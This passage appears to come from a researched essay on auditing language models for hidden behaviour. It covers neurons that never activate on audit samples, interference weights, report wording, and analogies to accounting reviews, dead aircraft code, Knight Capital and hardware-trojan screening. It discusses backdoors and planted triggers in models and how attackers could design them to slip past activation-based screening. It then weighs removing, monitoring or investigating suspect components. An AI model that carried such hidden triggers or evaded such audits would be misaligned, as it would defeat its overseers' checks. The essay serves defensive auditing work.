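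Interference weights raise the opposite problem, because training produces them without selecting for their effects. When a model stores many features along overlapping directions, a connection that helps with one feature also creates weak, unwanted connections to others, which interpretability researchers call interference weights. They can survive training if the features involved rarely occur together.

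Suppose that a neuron's input is a sum of features, with feature $j$ present at strength $s_j$ along a direction $d_j$ of length 1. Training has made the neuron a detector for one rare concept $c$, with input weights $5d_c$ and a bias of −2. Its pre-activation is

$$5s_c + 5\sum_{j\neq c} s_j\,(d_c\cdot d_j) - 2$$

The sum is the interference. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $d_c$, that feature adds 0.5 to the pre-activation when present at strength 1. One such feature leaves the pre-activation far below zero. Five at once add 2.5 and raise it to +0.5, so the neuron activates although its concept is absent.

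On the selected-effects view, responding to those five features is not the neuron's function, just as thumping is not the heart's. On the causal-role view, whether it is depends on which capacity we want to explain. The response contributes nothing to the model's ability to recognise the rare concept, but it could contribute to the model's tendency to go wrong on strange combinations of words. An attacker could exploit that tendency without planting anything. If the rare concept never appeared in the audit sample, auditors might first see the neuron activate on the five features together, and could easily mistake it for a detector of that combination.

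## How should auditors treat components with no observed activations?

An auditor who finds silent components has to decide what to say and what, if anything, to do about them. The table lists claims an auditor might want to make, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The component was silent in this sample | A log of activations that names the checkpoint, the inputs, the token positions and the threshold |
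| It activates on less than a share $p$ of inputs from this source | Enough independent documents from the same source |
| Ordinary performance doesn't need it | Tests with the component removed, on every kind of use that counts as ordinary |
| No permitted input can activate it | A proof that covers every permitted input, repeated whenever the weights change |
| It represents X | Inputs that activate it, including X in varied wording and close misses without X, plus evidence that later layers use it |
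| The model has no hidden behaviour | No known method can establish this for an open-ended language model |

The order is only rough because the claims concern different things. A proof that no permitted input can activate a component also settles the three claims above it, but it doesn't show what the component represents. The last claim doesn't follow from any combination of the others. Even if an auditor proved that every silent component was unreachable, the model could still have a backdoor that runs through components active on ordinary text, as the Gaperon backdoors partly do.

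### Wording the report

An auditor could defend this sentence:

> Neuron 1,204 in layer 17 of this checkpoint had an activation of exactly zero at every token in a sample of 10,000 web documents (10 million tokens in total). We tested no other kind of input and draw no conclusion about what the neuron does when active.

But not this one:

> Neuron 1,204 is dead and therefore cannot contribute to harmful behaviour.

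Calling a neuron "dead" leaves out the sample on which it was tested, and saying what it "cannot" do treats a count of zero activations as proof. Writing that the audit found no evidence that the neuron is dangerous would be more cautious and true, but misleading, because the audit would probably have found none even if the neuron detected a trigger.

Accountants have standard wording for limited checks. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, covers reviews of company accounts in its *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012). In a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures fit together. If no problem turns up, the accountant writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the accounts are materially wrong. The accountant must also explain that a review involves substantially less work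 than an audit.

An AI auditor could borrow the phrase, but readers might take it to mean too much. Accountants may use it only after doing enough work to reach a meaningful level of assurance. Questioning managers and comparing figures can uncover many errors, so it is informative when accountants find none. Running ordinary text through a model uncovers hardly any well-hidden triggers, so an auditor who did only that would probably find nothing even if the model had one. Accounts also cover a period that has ended and are prepared under agreed rules, whereas a model keeps receiving new inputs and AI auditors have no agreed rules for what counts as hidden behaviour.

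The standard's rules for missing evidence are a better fit. Suppose an accountant can't get enough evidence. If undetected errors could matter but would affect only part of the accounts, the accountant gives a conclusion with a stated exception. If they could affect the accounts as a whole, the accountant must decline to give a conclusion and explain why. A hidden behaviour could affect almost anything a model does, so an auditor who had tested only ordinary text could write:

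> We express no conclusion on whether this model behaves differently on inputs unlike those we tested, because we could not obtain enough evidence.

### Code that no test has run

Aviation engineers have a similar problem with software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of critical systems measure which parts of the code their tests run and must account for the rest. NASA and Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, list the same four reasons why tests might miss code.

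| Why no test ran the code | What the developer does | Closest case in a network |
|---|---|---|
| It does something essential that no requirement mentions | Adds the requirement and tests for it | A useful capacity that nobody thought to test |
| A requirement covers it, but no test does | Adds a test | A rare-concept detector that the sample missed |
| No requirement calls for it (dead code) | Removes it | A training leftover |
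| It is meant to run only in other configurations (deactivated code) | Shows that it can't run by accident | A capacity for a language that this service doesn't offer |

The comparison with software fails because neurons have no written requirements. Developers tell dead code from deactivated code by checking what each piece is for, but an auditor has no such record for a silent neuron. The four reasons also leave out code that someone has deliberately hidden.

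Old code can be dangerous even if nobody hid it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a broker lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 it installed new code meant to replace Power Peg, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders with the flag set reached that server and started the old code, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter. The old code made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

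Power Peg became dangerous after one change elsewhere disabled its safeguard and another gave its old trigger a new meaning. Nobody could have predicted this from its nine years without use. Fine-tuning could similarly make a silent neuron dangerous, so an auditor should repeat the activation count after every update to the weights.

Knight's case is a weaker argument for deleting silent neurons than for deleting unused code. Knight's engineers knew what Power Peg did and that they no longer needed it, so they could have deleted it safely from every server. An auditor usually doesn't know what a silent neuron does or whether the model needs it.

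### Unused circuits in chips

In chip design, researchers have tried removing everything that the tests left unused. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-step method intended to protect processors from malicious circuits added by a rogue designer.

1. It lists all pairs of signals in which one signal feeds into the other, directly or indirectly.
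2. It simulates the chip on its standard tests and crosses off a pair as soon as the two signals differ. The circuitry between the signals of any remaining pair has acted like a plain wire in every test.
3. It replaces that circuitry with an actual wire and adds a check that raises an alarm whenever the original circuit would have done something else.
4. On an alarm, software works out what the current instruction should have done and carries it out by another route.

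In one design, the method started with 3,046 pairs, and three sets of tests reduced these to 39. Only one of the 39 came from the planted circuit and the other 38 were false positives, so a lack of activity is weak evidence of tampering. Ordinary programs needed some of the legitimate circuits the researchers had removed, which set off alarms, but the programs still ran correctly. On average, the software added only 0.3% to their running time and the extra hardware added 1.4%. The method blocked all three attacks tested, although the processor couldn't continue after one of them.

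The fourth step has no good counterpart in a language model. A processor's instruction set defines the correct result of every instruction, so software can compute that result without the suspect circuit. Nobody has a comparable definition of a language model's correct replies. An auditor could get the missing reply from the unmodified model, but that model still contains the suspect component.

Another weakness of screening by tests is that an attacker can design malicious circuits that it doesn't flag, as *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) showed. The same weakness applies to networks.

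### What removal can't reveal

Removing silent neurons may seem free, and on the audit sample it is. The output of a ReLU block is a sum of each neuron's activation times its output weights. If neuron $i$ has an activation of exactly zero on every token $x$ in the sample, then for each of those tokens

$$\sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j \;=\; \sum_{j \neq i} a_j(x)\,v_j$$

The next layer's input is therefore unchanged, and so is the input to every layer after it, so the model's output doesn't change. This also holds if the auditor removes thousands of such neurons at once.

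Removing neurons that never activate on a sample cannot change the model's score on that sample, so an unchanged score is no evidence that the removal was safe. Auditors can detect any harm only by testing on other data. For example, suppose that one document in 50,000 is in a rare language and that some neurons activate only on that language. A sample of 10,000 documents has an 82% chance of containing none in that language, so the neurons would probably appear inactive. Removing them could make the model worse at the language without changing any score the auditor had measured.

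A neuron that helps the model refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes might never activate on ordinary web text, and removing it could make the model more dangerous. Before permanently removing a component, an auditor should test the model without it on rare or sensitive inputs, such as text in minor languages and requests the model should refuse.

A second random sample from the same source can put an upper bound on how often removing a whole set of neurons would change the model's output. If none of the neurons activates on any of 10,000 new documents, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03% of documents from that source, with 95% confidence. The first sample can't provide this bound, because the auditor used it to choose the neurons.

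The argument doesn't apply to gated neurons, which are rarely exactly zero. If each of 3,000 neurons adds a vector of length 0.01 to the residual stream, and the vectors all point roughly the same way, removing the neurons shifts the stream by a distance of about 30. The auditor has to measure the effect of removing them together, even on the original sample.

### Ignore, remove, watch or investigate

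Besides ignoring or removing a silent component, an auditor can investigate it further or recommend that the operator monitor it. Monitoring means recording the first time the component activates in use. A ReLU neuron counts as active at any value above zero. For a gated neuron, the operator could set the threshold at the largest value seen in the audit. Monitoring takes little extra computation because the model calculates the activation anyway.

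Responding to the alerts is harder. Before the market opened on the day of the failure, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An operator who watches 10,000 silent neurons will get at most 10,000 first activations, which a team could review over time, but watching 22 million silent latents could produce far too many to review. A first activation may also come just before the harm, so the service has to hold back any risky action until someone has reviewed the alert.

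Auditors can investigate a component with no observed activations by inspecting the weights, comparing them with those of a related model, and searching for an input that activates the component. This takes more skilled work than watching for it to activate, but it can reveal a problem before anyone uses the model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the circumstances. A company wants to use a model with a group of silent neurons. Let $q$ be the probability that the group is part of a planted behaviour, which would cause $10 million of damage on average if nobody stopped it. There is also a 5% chance that the group does something rare but useful, and losing that function would cost $400,000.

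- Ignoring the neurons costs nothing upfront and prevents nothing.
- Removing them prevents 80% of the expected damage, because a planted behaviour might survive in other components. It also has an expected cost of $20,000 in lost abilities (5% of $400,000).
- Watching them costs $3,000 and prevents 70% of the expected damage.
- Investigating them costs $40,000 and prevents 85%.

The expected cost of watching, for example, is \$3,000 plus 30% of $q \times \$10$ million. The table gives the totals for three values of $q$.

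| Response | Company's own training ($q$ = 0.001%) | Traceable third-party model ($q$ = 0.1%) | Unknown edits ($q$ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | **$100** | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Remove | $20,020 | $22,000 | $120,000 |
| Watch | $3,030 | **$6,000** | $153,000 |
| Investigate | $40,015 | $41,500 | **$115,000** |

The cheapest response is different in each column. Removal is cheapest only when $q$ is between 1.7% and 4%. But if the chance that the neurons do something useful were 0.5% instead of 5%, removal would cost $4,000 in the second column and $102,000 in the third, making it the cheapest in both. The audit sample provides almost no evidence about whether the neurons support abilities it didn't cover, so the auditor would have to estimate that chance from tests on other data.

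Instead of dealing with the neurons, the company could also limit the damage a planted behaviour could do, for example by restricting the model's permissions. If this cut the possible damage from $10 million to $1 million, the expected cost of ignoring the neurons in the third column would fall from $500,000 to $50,000. Unlike removing the neurons, restricting permissions also helps against planted behaviours that run through components active on ordinary text.

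### Who made the model, and who changed it

Developers who trained a model can check whether a silent neuron was ever active during training and when it stopped. They can reasonably ignore most of their silent neurons, provided the released weights are the ones they trained. Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee with write access could alter the weights before release. They recommend a cryptographically signed record of where a model came from and how it has changed since. Such a record lets users detect later changes to a file and verify who signed it, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

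For a third-party checkpoint, the auditor should ask which model it started from, what the supplier changed, and what evidence earlier audits provide. If the declared original model is available, the auditor can compare the weights and investigate only the silent neurons that changed far more than their neighbours. These checks are needed even if the checkpoint has been downloaded many times.

If nobody can say who edited a checkpoint, it is usually best to use a traceable release instead. In the example, this would be the cheapest choice if switching cost less than about $100,000. A company that has to use the checkpoint should keep credentials and important files out of the model's reach, log its commands and network calls, and have a person approve any action with serious consequences. Zeng and colleagues recommend such limits for users of AI agents in general.

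Auditors should treat silent latents in a dictionary differently, because they are part of the auditing tool rather than the model. Deleting one can't make the model safer or less capable. The auditor should report how many there are and perhaps train a better dictionary, for example by centring the activations first. Erasing the latent's direction from the model's own activity is much riskier, because the model may use that direction even though the latent never activated. If a service feeds the dictionary's reconstructions back into the model, the dictionary is part of the system, and the auditor should check its origin as carefully as the model's.

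### What auditors have to inspect

Current US commitments don't settle how far auditors must look inside a model. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

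| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for these safeguards and, if possible, have independent board members check whether it is keeping its promises |

None of these five commitments mentions weights or activations, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

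The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The article that sets out this duty doesn't specify whether the evaluation must include the model's internals.

Auditors may therefore have to negotiate access themselves. Under the accounting standard, an accountant normally shouldn't accept a review if the necessary information is likely to be unavailable, and managers must agree in advance to provide all the relevant information they know of. For an AI auditor, the equivalent would include the weights, the training records and permission to run any input while recording activations. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't tell whether a component activated.
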